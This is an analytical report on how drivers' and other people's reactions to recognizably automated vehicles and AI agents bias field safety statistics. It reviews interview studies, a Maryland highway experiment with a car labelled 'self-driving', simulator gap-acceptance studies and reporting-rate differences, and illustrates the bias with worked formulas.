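# How human reactions to recognizably AI agents bias evidence about their safety

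## What field safety data measures and how other people's reactions enter it

Field safety data are records of accidents, failures and near misses that occur when a system is in real use, rather than in laboratory tests or simulation. Regulators, insurers and developers rely on them to judge how safe an AI system is. Automated cars are the usual example, but chatbots, physical robots and software agents that buy and sell produce them too. Most of these systems deal with people, who can often tell that they are dealing with AI. If people treat the system differently than they would a human driver or clerk, the number of incidents changes, and so does any safety estimate based on it.

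Suppose a driver needs to change lanes in heavy traffic, and the gap in front of the car beside her is tight. She sees sensors on its roof and nobody at the wheel, and concludes that it is a robotaxi, a taxi driven entirely by software. She pulls in because she expects it to brake. If a human had been driving, she might have waited.

*It's just another car driving* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2025) quotes this reasoning from one of 52 people interviewed in US cities where driverless cars operate: "I can definitely merge in front of that robot car". InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a driver who goes first at stop signs, even out of turn, when the other car is a Waymo robotaxi. In the interviews, 10 people described taking advantage of automated cars, for instance by cutting them off or stepping out in front of them, but 19 described being more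 cautious around them and 17 described letting them pass first. These figures count the people who mentioned each behavior, so they don't give a rate per encounter. The researchers also could not check the accounts against events on the road, and highly educated people were overrepresented among the interviewees.

In this report, a *counterpart* is a person who encounters the system, such as another driver, a pedestrian, a customer or a player in a game. *Recognizability* is whether counterparts can tell from the system's label, looks or conduct that AI runs it. Automated cars in American cities are easy to recognize. Of the 52 interviewees, 50 mentioned the sensors as a sign and 34 the absence of a driver, though 7 said people could mistake the cars for mapping or ride-hailing vehicles. A *reaction effect* is a change in a counterpart's behavior caused by knowing or believing that the system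 is AI. A *conduct effect* is a change caused by how the system acts, whether or not anyone recognizes it as AI. A *novelty effect* is a reaction to something unusual that fades as people get used to it.

### The size of the bias

Sort the behavior of counterparts into kinds, and call each kind b: cutting in, driving as usual, hanging back. Let h(b) be the system's incident rate when it meets behavior b, and let P(b | recognized) be the share of encounters in which counterparts who recognize the system behave that way. The observed incident rate is then a weighted average:

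observed rate = Σ P(b | recognized) × h(b), summed over all b

Had nobody recognized the system, the weights would have been P(b | unrecognized). Subtracting one sum from the other gives the bias relative to unrecognized use:

bias = Σ [P(b | recognized) − P(b | unrecognized)] × h(b)

As a made-up example, suppose a system fails in 1% of encounters with aggressive people and 0.1% of ordinary encounters, and that 10% of its encounters are aggressive when nobody recognizes it as an AI.

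| Invented scenario | Aggressive share | Incident rate | Compared with unrecognized use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognized | 10% | 0.19% | – |
| Recognition halves aggression | 5% | 0.145% | about 24% lower |
| Recognition doubles aggression | 20% | 0.28% | about 47% higher |

The software is identical in all three rows. With only two kinds of behavior, the bias equals the change in the aggressive share times the difference between the two failure rates. In the middle row, that is −5 percentage points times 0.9 percentage points, or −0.045 percentage points. A system that handles aggressive and ordinary counterparts equally well therefore shows no bias, however strongly people react to it. A system with one marked weakness can show a large bias after a small shift in behavior. Collecting more miles with a larger fleet reduces the random error in the estimate but not the bias.

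The most common reaction does not determine whether the incident rate rises or falls either. Suppose the same invented system also encounters cautious behavior, with a failure rate of 0.02%, and that after recognition 40% of encounters are cautious, 45% ordinary and 15% aggressive. The incident rate is then 0.203%, about 7% above the unrecognized rate, although far more people have become careful than have become aggressive. Interview counts like 19 against 10 therefore cannot show by themselves whether a crash rate has risen or fallen.

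The formula makes two assumptions. The first is that h(b) is the same with and without recognition, which holds only if the kinds of behavior are defined narrowly enough. If a driver leaves a one-second gap when cutting in front of a robotaxi but a three-second gap in front of a human driver, an analyst who files both under "cutting in" will mistake the change in h(b) for a fault in the system. The second is that incidents are counted per encounter. Some of the interviewees avoided automated cars altogether, for instance by changing their route, which lowers the crash rate per mile by reducing the number of encounters.

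### Reactions to a label, to conduct and to novelty

The interviewee who merges in front of robot cars explained that they will stop. The driver recognizes a particular car as a robot car and then applies a belief about how such cars behave, so the reaction effect and the effect of conduct can both enter a single decision. Separating them requires a comparison that holds either conduct or recognizability fixed. If the same car drives the same way with and without its markings, any difference in how people treat it is a reaction effect. If two equally recognizable cars drive differently, a difference in how people treat them points to conduct.

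Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) come close to the latter comparison in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*. They extracted about 2,600 encounters at all-way stops from driving data published by Waymo and the ride-hailing company Lyft. Both fleets carried conspicuous sensors. When a human driver went first, they calculated the hardest braking the automated car would have needed to avoid a collision. Where paths crossed, this averaged 0.65 meters per second squared for Lyft's cars and 0.39 for Waymo's. Human drivers who went first had also more often been on course to arrive second when the other car was Lyft's than when it was Waymo's, which suggests they sped up or refused to yield. Rahmani and colleagues think Lyft's more hesitant driving encouraged this.

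Recognition alone cannot easily explain a difference between two visibly automated fleets. But the fleets drove mostly in different cities and looked different, and the braking measure depends partly on how fast the automated car approaches. In the Lyft data, human drivers who went second behind another human had a braking figure of 0.61, almost the same as Lyft's cars. Waymo's low figure is therefore the unusual result on that measure, and "exploited" may be too strong a word for what happened to Lyft.

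An autonomous car's driving behavior can also change while its markings stay the same. Futurism, citing a Wall Street Journal interview, reports that Waymo set out to make its cars "confidently assertive" because their earlier caution had disrupted traffic. Drivers who learned to expect that caution may keep cutting in front of the cars for some time after the change.

People's reactions also change over time. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) summarizes earlier research on robots in museums, shopping malls and schools, which found that engagement dips or changes and people behave differently as the novelty fades. In the online and in-person experiments in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), robots steered people over a handful of interactions, then lost their influence as people adapted. One of Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees had grown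 so used to automated cars that each was just "another car on the road".

Familiarity can return people to ordinary behavior, but it can also teach them what they can get away with. Another interviewee said that playing with the cars had "gotten really fun", and people who described the cars as reliable were more likely to speak of taking advantage of them. A correlation among 52 interviews is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that people become less cautious over time and gradually learn to exploit the cars. If so, safety records from the first and fifth years of a deployment could be biased in opposite directions.

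### Three questions for the same data

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that an evaluator should decide what claim to evaluate before asking what evidence would support it. Data that companies collect for monitoring or compliance may be accurate and still fail to support a comparison between systems. The paper covers deployed AI in general, with automated driving as the case study. Its argument applies directly to people's reactions to AI agents, because whether a reaction counts as a bias depends on the question the evaluator is asking.

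Some safety questions are about a deployment as it is, including how people react to it. For example, a city may want to know how many people its marked robotaxis will injure next year under much the same conditions. If other drivers keep more distance from the robotaxis and fewer drivers crash as a result, fewer people are injured, so correcting the estimate for that reaction would make it wrong.

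One may instead ask how competent the system is when people treat it as they would treat a person. The right weights are then P(b | unrecognized), and people's reaction to recognizing the system is a bias. Readers often try to answer this question by comparing the automated fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same area. If people treated the fleet differently because of how it looked, those readers credit or blame the software for something other people did.

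One may also ask how safe the system will be after a change, such as a company removing the markings, a fleet growing from hundreds of cars to tens of thousands, or the public getting used to the system. The right weights are then the ones that will apply after the change, which nobody has observed yet. In the invented example where recognition halved aggression, the incident rate was 0.145%. If the caution wears off, the rate returns to 0.19%, a rise of 31% with no change in the software. If drivers then learn to exploit the system and the aggressive share reaches 20%, the rate is 0.28%, nearly double the original figure. An official who had read the early record as a forecast would probably suspect a fault in the latest software update.

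An analyst cannot answer the questions about competence and the future from a total count of incidents. That requires the failure rate for each kind of counterpart behavior, which means knowing what counterparts were doing before each incident and how often they did the same thing without one. Lin and colleagues point out that the detailed logs needed for this are often held by the operator, which has an interest in the result. If recognition has made aggressive encounters rare, even complete logs may contain too few of them to estimate how the system handles them, and those encounters will matter if people become less cautious. Data on how caution fades are scarcer still. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of research, notes that drivers may change which gaps in traffic they are willing to enter as they meet more automated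 cars, and that datasets tracking such changes over time do not yet exist at scale.

### Changes in what people report

Recognizing an AI agent can affect what gets recorded as well as what happens. After a light bump between two private cars, the drivers may leave without reporting it. If one of the cars is a well-known company's robotaxi, someone may call the police, and the company may file a report because it has its own legal duty to do so.

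Automated vehicles' crashes are reported much more often than human drivers' crashes, even before anyone reacts to a label. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations by researchers from Waymo, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, universities and other companies, compares the reporting rules for the two. At the time, a federal order required companies to report any crash of an automated vehicle that caused property damage, injury or death. Fewer than half of human drivers' crashes with injury or damage are reported to the police, according to national estimates, and about a third of those with injuries go unreported. A raw comparison will therefore make an automated fleet look worse than it is. For example, if two hypothetical fleets crash equally often but one reports every crash and the other reports half, the first will appear twice as dangerous.

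Scanlon and colleagues describe several remedies. Analysts can restrict both datasets to crashes with an objective sign of severity, such as an airbag deployment, or increase the human crash counts to account for an estimated number of missing reports. In a 2017 study, Teoh and Kidd addressed recognition more directly. They read accounts of automated cars' crashes and judged whether each would normally have been reported to the police if the car had not belonged to a well-known company. That judgment is subjective, but it addresses the right question. Seemingly objective signs of severity can also mislead. Operators often have an automated car towed after a mild collision because its sensors no longer work, when a person could have driven an ordinary car home, so counting towed vehicles overstates the severity of robotaxi crashes.

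Unlike a reaction effect, reporting bias changes the number of reports without changing the number of injuries. It distorts the answers to all three questions, including how safe the present deployment is, a question for which a real change in behavior needs no correction.

### Earlier research on the same problem

Traffic researchers have long known that people respond to safety measures in ways the designers did not plan. The OECD's *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990) gave the field its standard definition of *behavioral adaptation*, which is behavior that follows a change to the road system and that the people who introduced the change did not intend. For example, a driver who gets better brakes and starts following other cars more closely gives up some of the expected gain in safety. An engineer who estimates the safety benefit of the brakes from stopping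 distances alone will overestimate it.

With the brakes, the driver who has the new equipment adapts, whereas around a robotaxi the people who adapt are other road users, who did not choose the change. Rahmani and colleagues use "behavioral adaptation" in this second sense, for the changes human drivers make in yielding, gap acceptance and acceleration when they deal with automated vehicles rather than other humans. Their definition covers both reaction and conduct effects, so a finding of "behavioral adaptation" does not show whether drivers would have treated an unmarked car the same way if it had driven identically.

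Separate research concerns people who change their behavior because someone is observing them. This is called the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone factory near Chicago where researchers studied workers between 1924 and 1933. In *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) found 19 studies designed to measure it, and 12 of them gave statistically significant evidence of some effect. The studies differed so much that the reviewers could say little about the effect's size, its causes or the conditions under which it appears.

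Automated cars carry cameras, and people know it. One of Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees always waves at them. Some of the politeness robotaxis receive could be a response to being filmed, and a human-driven mapping car with the same equipment might receive it too. The best available figures come from research settings. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, pooled nine studies and estimated that 15% of participants said they had changed their behavior because of a camera, with a confidence interval from 8% to 23%. Six of the publications they reviewed reported that people grew more comfortable and reacted less the longer they spent on camera. Most of this evidence is self-reported, and study participants, unlike drivers near a robotaxi, have usually agreed to take part.

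## A car marked "self-driving" on Maryland highways

Rahmani and colleagues compared two fleets that drivers could recognize about equally well but that drove differently. A 2019 experiment on public highways in Maryland instead changed the label on one car and kept its driving the same. The research company Westat ran the experiment for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, which did not publish the results until June 2026. *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher in the back seat watched 3,758 drivers overtake the car over 48 trips.

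The car was a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, a feature that steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. A person sat at the wheel on every trip. For 32 of the trips, the team made the car look self-driving by adding a fake sensor pod to the roof and a wrap with the words "self-driving" and "automated vehicle" to the sides and rear. An illuminated sign on the back of the pod read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". For the other 16 trips, the team left all of this off. The rear windows were tinted on every trip, which helped hide the observer.

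The car also had two driving styles. In the automated style, Super Cruise controlled the car, which kept strictly to the speed limit, and the driver's hands stayed out of sight below the steering wheel. In the manual style, the driver kept both hands high on the wheel, matched the flow of traffic up to 5 mph above the limit, and let the speed vary by about 5 mph.

Three appearances and two driving styles make six conditions, with eight trips in each. Because every appearance is paired with both styles, the design can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the driving.

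The comparison between driving styles is harder to interpret than the one between labels because the styles also differed in whether the driver's hands were visible, and a driver with no hands on the wheel is itself a sign of automation. Few people seem to have noticed this difference, however. With no markings on the car, 17 of 612 passing drivers (2.8%) took a long look at it in the manual style and 18 of 588 (3.1%) in the automated style. With markings, the figures were 28.3% and 30.9%.

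The same researcher drove every trip, wearing sunglasses and avoiding eye contact. The car stayed mostly in the right lane of a loop of highways north of Washington, leaving and rejoining at set points to meet new traffic. All trips took place in daylight and fair weather, outside rush hour. The observer recorded only passenger cars overtaking in the next lane, since truck drivers sat too high to see. A camera timed the overtaking, while a forward-facing sensor and a rear radar measured the gaps to the cars ahead and behind.

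### What the other drivers did

In the table below, a long look is one the observer judged to last more than two seconds. Tailgating means following less than one second behind the car for at least 20 seconds. A cut-in means entering the lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead of the car (about 53 feet at 60 mph). The tailgating row counts only drivers who were following the car, and the cut-in row counts only those who were entering its lane.

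| Behavior | No markings | Marked, "Automation OFF" | Marked, "Automation ON" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long look at the car | 35 of 1,200 (2.9%) | 354 of 1,246 (28.4%) | 404 of 1,312 (30.8%) |
| Surprised expression | 1 of 1,200 (0.1%) | 49 of 1,246 (3.9%) | 88 of 1,312 (6.7%) |
| Moved a lane away while passing | 31 of 1,231 (2.5%) | 54 of 1,300 (4.2%) | 74 of 1,386 (5.3%) |
| Tailgating | 75 of 675 (11.1%) | 105 of 743 (14.1%) | 72 of 705 (10.2%) |
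| Cut-in | 51 of 431 (11.8%) | 58 of 455 (12.7%) | 59 of 414 (14.3%) |

By far the largest effect was on attention. Across both signs, 758 of 2,558 drivers (29.6%) took a long look at the marked car, about ten times the share for the unmarked one. Twenty drivers waved or gestured at the marked car, and people in 28 passing cars seemed to be photographing or filming it, while nobody did either to the unmarked car.

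The markings also changed how people drove. Of the 2,686 drivers who overtook the marked car, 128 (4.8%) moved a lane farther away as they passed, nearly twice the share for the unmarked car. Those who stayed in the next lane took an average of 5.5 to 6 seconds to pass, compared with about 4.5 for the unmarked car. They covered the same stretch of the camera's view in each case, so their speed relative to the car was roughly a fifth lower. They may have been cautious or slowed down to look.

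How the car was driven also affected other drivers, but less than the markings did. Drivers moved away in 4.7% of cases when Super Cruise was on and in 3.4% when it was off. They took slightly longer to pass when the car was driven manually, and Jenness and colleagues suggest this may be because it was going faster. The effect of the markings on passing times did not differ significantly between the two driving styles.

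Tailgating and cutting in, the two behaviors that would most directly test an automated car's software, did not differ significantly between the marked and unmarked car, but this doesn't show that the label had no effect on them. Cut-ins rose from 11.8% to 13.5% when the car was marked, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 2 percentage points lower to 5 points higher. The label could therefore have made cut-ins almost 1.5 times as common, or somewhat rarer.

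The share of lane entries that were cut-ins could also rise if the label scared off all but the boldest drivers, even as fewer drivers pulled in. That does not seem to have happened, since about 27 vehicles per trip entered the lane ahead of the car with or without markings.

### Novelty and the ON and OFF signs

The comparison between marked and unmarked trips cannot separate a reaction to automation from a reaction to novelty. A Cadillac with a box on its roof and covered in lettering for a pizza chain might have drawn the same looks, and some drivers might have moved away from it too. The experiment had no sham label condition of this kind, with an equally odd car but no self-driving message.

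Jenness and colleagues acknowledge this and address it by comparing the ON and OFF signs. The car looked nearly identical and was equally novel with either sign, so any difference in drivers' reactions should come from what the sign meant. They found that more drivers looked surprised and fewer tailgated when the sign read ON.

The tailgating result is the more interesting of the two, because it comes from radar and concerns safety. Taken at face value, it suggests that people keep more distance when they believe software is driving. The published test gives p = 0.022, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 2% of the time if the sign made no difference. (The published table comparing the signs lists 735 followers for ON, a misprint. The counts by condition add up to 705, and that total reproduces the test result.)

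The figure for the unmarked car makes it harder to accept that drivers were keeping their distance from automation. If they were, the ON figure should be well below the unmarked car's, and the OFF figure should be close to it. Instead, ON (10.2%) is close to the unmarked car (11.1%) and OFF (14.1%) is further from it, though neither sign differs significantly from no markings at all. Much of the contrast between ON and OFF therefore comes from unusually close following behind the car whose sign said its automation was off. Curious drivers may have moved up to read a puzzling sign, for example, but the data don't test this or any other explanation.

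Chance could also explain some of the differences. The sign's effect could be tested on eight outcomes: passing time, lane changes away, long looks, surprise, gestures, camera use, tailgating and cut-ins. Even if the sign affected none of them, eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one "significant" result about a third of the time. Jenness and colleagues did not correct for this. The Bonferroni correction, a simple method, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00625 here. The tailgating result does not meet that threshold. The result for surprise does (p = 0.002), but surprise was also the outcome that depended most on the observer's opinion of a stranger's face.

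The other six comparisons found no significant difference between ON and OFF, but this does not prove that people were reacting to novelty alone. The sides of the car still read "self-driving" when the sign was switched to OFF. A driver who saw those words and missed or ignored the small sign on the roof would have reacted to automation in both conditions, so the results would look the same. Because the signs only test whether people care that automation is on at the moment, they can't show how people would have treated an equally strange car that had nothing to do with automation.

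### The observer, the blocks and the trips

The observer knew which markings the car carried. *Two NHTSA-Sponsored Research Projects in Maryland* (Jenness, 2018) describes a plan to film other drivers and, in the final study, have people who did not know the condition code their glances from the video. In pilot tests, however, the cameras could not show drivers' faces clearly enough, so a single observer in the moving car had to judge in real time whether a look lasted more than two seconds and whether a face was surprised. The observer's expectations could easily shift borderline cases, but they would have to be very strong to turn 3% into 30%, so the finding that people stared is reliable even if the exact figure is off. Passing times, tailgating and cut-ins came from video or sensors and depended much less on the observer.

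The 2018 plan also included counting evasive maneuvers when other cars merged, which would have been closer to a measure of near misses than anything in the published results.

The wrap took too much work to apply and remove for the team to randomize the order of marked and unmarked trips. They ran half of the unmarked trips first, then all the marked ones, then the other unmarked ones. Splitting the unmarked trips this way guards against a steady drift in traffic over the months, but not against something unusual during the middle block, such as roadworks or school holidays. The ON and OFF trips both fell within that block, so its timing affects the comparison between them less.

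A less visible weakness lies in the statistics. The tests treat every driver as independent, but drivers on the same trip share the same traffic, weather and observer. On a crowded afternoon, many people follow closely at once, and 45 followers then carry less information than 45 drivers from 45 different days. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of drivers per trip and ρ is the correlation between drivers on the same trip. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and dividing it by the design effect gives a rough correction. The tailgating comparison had about 45 followers per trip and a chi-square of 5.18. If ρ were only 0.01, the design effect would be 1.44, the statistic would fall to 3.6, and p would rise to about 0.06. The link between markings and lane changes would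 remain significant until ρ reached about 0.02. The result for long looks, with a chi-square of 350, would remain significant under any plausible correlation. Nobody can calculate ρ without results for individual trips. Simulator studies avoid much of the problem by giving every participant the same encounter, but they involve no real danger.

The study's place and time also limit its findings. Highway drivers rarely need to work out who goes first, as they do at the all-way stops in Rahmani and colleagues' data. In 2019, companies were testing automated cars in San Francisco, Pittsburgh and Phoenix, but not around Washington, so nearly everyone on these roads was probably meeting one for the first time. In interviews with Nordhoff and colleagues, people who cut off robotaxis said they did so because they expected the cars to brake. Maryland drivers had had no chance to learn this. The lack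 of a clear rise in cut-ins is therefore weak evidence about a city where people have shared the streets with robotaxis for years. Jenness and colleagues also expect that drivers may adapt as such cars become familiar.

### Room, time alongside and distraction

Some drivers left an empty lane between themselves and the marked car, which makes a sideswipe less likely, so a marked fleet could record fewer of these crashes than an identical unmarked one. But only about 2 more drivers in every 100 moved away, and the rest spent longer beside the car. Suppose 100 drivers overtake each version, those who move away spend no time alongside, and the others take the average passing time. Drivers would then spend a total of about 440 seconds beside the unmarked car and about 550 beside the marked one. By that rough measure, the markings increased exposure by a quarter. Slower passing may also make each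 second safer, so the experiment does not show whether the marked car faced more or less danger from the side.

The risk to the passing drivers themselves is clearer, because a driver looking at the marked car is not looking at the one ahead. The two-second threshold comes from *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006), which used 18 months of recordings from everyday driving. It compared where drivers were looking before crashes and near-crashes with where they were looking in randomly chosen stretches of ordinary driving. The risk of a crash or near-crash at least doubled when drivers looked away from the road ahead for more than two seconds in total. Shorter glances did not significantly raise the risk.

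Suppose, for illustration, that every long look in Maryland doubled a driver's risk for the length of the overtaking maneuver. With 2.9% of drivers looking, the average risk would be 1.029 times that of attentive drivers. With 29.6% looking, it would be 1.296 times, about 26% higher than in the first case. The real increase could be much lower. Looking at a car one is overtaking serves a purpose, at least at first, and Klauer and colleagues found that driving-related glances, such as mirror checks, were associated with lower risk.

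Glances shorter than two seconds can also be dangerous. In the National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014), which covers only rear-end crashes and near-crashes, most of the crashes involved glances this short. Typically, the driver looked away just before the car in front began to slow and did not look back until it was too late. Distractions outside the vehicle, as a category, did not significantly raise risk, though many of the distractions in the study were too rare for a firm result. A long look at a marked car is therefore most dangerous in dense traffic, where the car ahead may brake at any moment. The Maryland team deliberately avoided the worst congestion.

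Distraction probably also depends on how conspicuous the marking is. Mercedes-Benz has tested exterior lamps that light up when a car's automated system is driving, a far smaller signal than a full wrap and a roof pod. *ADS Marker Lamps* summarizes the company's field tests on public roads in the United States and Germany, which found that the lamps neither impeded traffic nor caused unnecessary risk to others. This is a manufacturer's assessment of its own product, but it is consistent with the idea that drivers can tell a car is automated without staring at it.

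If staring does cause crashes, the marked car's record will usually not include them. A driver might look at a robotaxi for three seconds and hit the car ahead while the robotaxi drives on untouched. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which defines the crashes companies must report, counts an automated vehicle as involved if it hits something. If there is no contact, the vehicle counts only if it contributes, or someone alleges that it contributed, through its "steering, braking, acceleration, or other operational performance". Distracting another driver by its appearance would not normally qualify. The company also has no duty to report a crash until it has notice of it, and it may never hear of a crash like this one.

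The crash may still count toward the human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers in the same area, because any police report would describe a collision between two human drivers. The automated fleet would then look slightly safer by comparison because of a crash that its own appearance helped to cause. As long as robotaxis make up a small share of traffic, such crashes can hardly change a citywide benchmark. They matter more to a city that wants to know how many injuries a marked fleet adds or prevents, because even a complete record of the fleet's own collisions would leave them out.

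## Whether drivers leave automated cars less room

In the Maryland experiment, a self-driving label made no clear difference to how often drivers cut in, but those drivers had had no chance to learn how automated cars behave. Other studies have used people who had some idea of what to expect, and most measure *gap acceptance*, a driver's choice to enter a space in traffic. The *critical gap* is the smallest space a driver will usually take, often given in seconds until the next car arrives. If drivers took smaller gaps in front of recognizable automated cars, those cars' crash record would look worse, and if they left larger gaps, it would look better.

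### Yellow cars in a Delft simulator

For *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2022), 95 people used a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Each drove the same route four times. At its three T-intersections, they had to stop and then find a gap in the traffic on the main road. In three of the four drives, half of the other vehicles were automated. In two of those three, the automated cars were yellow, and participants had seen beforehand what they looked like. In the third, the automated cars looked like the rest of the traffic.

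Reddy and colleagues also varied how the automated cars drove. One group of participants met "defensive" cars, which stayed 3.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Another met "aggressive" cars, which stayed 1.5 seconds behind, and a third met a mixture. The "aggressive" cars were aggressive only compared with the defensive ones, since the simulated human drivers followed at 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiment, calls them "less defensive" instead.

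The two driving styles looked the same at the intersections, because every gap was a random length between 3 and 10 seconds. Participants could learn how the automated cars drove only on the motorway and regional road that came first. At an intersection, they could apply that knowledge to a car only if it was yellow.

A conference summary of the experiment, *Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah), gives the average critical gaps:

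| Situation | Defensive group | Aggressive group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow automated cars in traffic, gap in front of one of them | 6.15 s | 6.86 s | 6.32 s |
| Yellow automated cars in traffic, gap in front of a human-driven car | 6.66 s | 6.69 s | 6.76 s |
| Automated cars looked like the rest | 6.53 s | 6.31 s | 6.48 s |

Drivers wanted a gap about 0.7 seconds longer in front of a yellow aggressive car than in front of a yellow defensive one, a highly statistically significant difference. The groups hardly differed in the gap they wanted in front of human-driven cars in the same traffic, so the participants were responding to particular cars rather than becoming more careful in general.

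When the automated cars looked like the rest, the order reversed, and drivers in the aggressive group took slightly smaller gaps. Reddy and colleagues conclude that aggressive automated cars make people more defensive if they can recognize the cars and more aggressive if they can't. The evidence that people become more aggressive is thin, because the test statistic was 0.131 against a threshold of 0.130, this was one of twelve comparisons, and the two groups were different people.

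In the remaining drive, the yellow cars drove like the human-driven ones, so this drive comes closest to changing only the label. The average critical gap was 6.33 seconds, compared with 6.43 in traffic with no automated cars. The 6.33-second average combines gaps in front of yellow and ordinary cars, so the effect for yellow cars alone could be larger, but it suggests that knowing a car was automated mattered little in itself. Knowing this mattered more when it helped drivers predict what the car would do.

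### What the same choices do to traffic

The 2025 paper fits a model to these choices. The probability that a driver accepts a gap is

p = e^U / (1 + e^U)

where U rises with the length of the gap. For an anxious driver on a first drive, in traffic with yellow less-defensive cars, the published coefficients give:

- in front of a yellow car: U = −6.88 + 0.85 × gap in seconds
- in front of a human-driven car: U = −4.12 + 0.45 × gap in seconds

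With a 5-second gap, this driver pulls out about 7% of the time in front of a yellow car and 13% of the time in front of a human-driven one. With a 9-second gap, the figures are 68% and 48%. The two curves cross at 6.9 seconds. Drivers were thus more reluctant to take tight gaps, which are the most likely to lead to a crash, in front of the yellow cars. However, the coefficients that separate the two curves just miss the 5% significance threshold (p = 0.063 and 0.054).

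For traffic with the more defensive cars, the best model used only the length of the gap, not the cars' appearance. The evidence that drivers gave way to recognizable assertive cars is therefore stronger than the evidence that they took advantage of recognizable defensive ones.

Reddy and colleagues then used the fitted choices in a traffic simulation of a single T-intersection. When 75% of the cars on the main road were automated and less defensive, making them recognizable raised the median delay on the side road by 82%, or about 75 seconds. On the main road, it slightly reduced delays for the automated cars and raised them by 0.8 seconds for the human-driven ones. The researchers think this is because drivers were pulling out in front of human-driven cars instead.

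If the same thing happens on real roads, each risky maneuver that drivers redirect from a robotaxi to a human-driven car will distort the comparison between them twice, by lowering the fleet's crash rate and raising the human benchmark. The simulation measured only delays, though, and it treated the uncertain coefficients as exact. It also left out impatience. Participants in the simulator never had to wait long, but a driver who has been stuck for an extra minute may start taking gaps she would normally refuse.

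### Experiments that disagree

Two other experiments found that drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of automated cars. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022), 18 men took part in a hidden-driver study, in which a person drives a car that others believe is automated. The car was a Toyota Prius, which sometimes carried a fake sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker. The same professional drove it with and without them, keeping his hands low on the wheel when the car was supposed to be automated. Each participant sat in his own parked car as the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out. Nobody pulled out, so the test measured willingness to do so without any danger.

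The participants accepted significantly shorter gaps in front of the marked Prius. Before the last three of the six marked runs, some read that the car drove very safely and could accurately predict what others would do. Their average critical gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds. The rest read that the car sometimes failed to detect its surroundings, and their average fell only slightly, from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds.

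Soni and colleagues also summarize a German simulator study by Trende and colleagues (2019), in which 17 drivers under time pressure were more likely to accept a gap in front of an automated car than in front of a human-driven one. Both kinds of car drove similarly, but participants had been told that the automated ones drove to avoid collisions.

Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024) found no such difference in *In the driver's mind*, a simulator experiment on overtaking. Thirty people decided whether to pass a slow car while another car approached from the opposite direction. In one session, they believed that the experimenter, sitting at a second steering wheel, was driving the oncoming car. The wheel was not connected to anything, and software drove the car in the same ways in both sessions. Across 3,438 decisions, people were about equally likely to overtake whether they believed the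 oncoming car was automated or driven by a person. The published coefficient implies, with 95% confidence, that the odds of overtaking were between 30% lower and 12% higher when the car was thought to be automated, so a large increase in boldness is unlikely.

Mohammad and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because Soni and Trende told participants how the automated cars would behave, while the studies that found no difference did not. But Soni's participants were already accepting shorter gaps in the marked runs before they read anything about the car's behavior. Two of the three earlier studies that Mohammad and colleagues cite as finding no difference were about pedestrians. The third was the Delft intersection experiment, where recognizing the cars did have an effect in combination with how they drove.

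The results are better explained if drivers respond to what they expect a car to do, whether that expectation comes from an information sheet or from somewhere else. The Delft participants could learn from watching the cars. Most of Soni's participants were highly educated and worked in technical fields, and they may have already believed that self-driving cars are cautious. In the overtaking experiment, expectations may have been less useful. The oncoming car first appeared 240 or 280 meters away, and people's decisions didn't change even when it braked hard.

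If this is right, people in a city with robotaxis will behave more like the informed participants than the uninformed ones, because they can learn from news reports, rides and daily encounters.

### Following distance and trust

Trust may also determine how closely people follow an automated car. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) describes a Chinese field test by Zhao and colleagues (2020) in which people followed a car that was sometimes recognizable as automated. When the car was recognizable, drivers who believed in the technology followed it more closely than they followed a human-driven car, and skeptics stayed farther back. Neither group changed its distance when the car wasn't recognizable. This is good evidence of a reaction effect, although the test included only ten drivers.

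Even if believers and skeptics were equally common, the believers could add more rear-end crashes than the skeptics prevent, because losing half a second of following time matters more to a driver who is already close than gaining half a second does to one who is far back. A fleet's safety record would then worsen as trust in its cars grew.

A US field test by Rahmati and colleagues (2019) suggests that drivers respond to how an automated car drives, even when it looks no different. Nine people followed a car that looked the same whether it was using an automated or a human speed profile. They drove closer and more smoothly behind the automated profile. Mahdinia and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the data and found that followers' speed also varied about 19% less behind that profile. Soni and colleagues list these as two studies, but both use the same nine drivers.

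Reddy and colleagues (2026) had 47 drivers follow a car in a simulator, and varied the car's look and driving style separately. They conclude that people leave less time and less space behind automated cars, but they found no robust differences when they directly compared typical values across the four combinations of look and style. Drivers' preferred time gaps did vary less from person to person when the car both looked and drove like an automated one.

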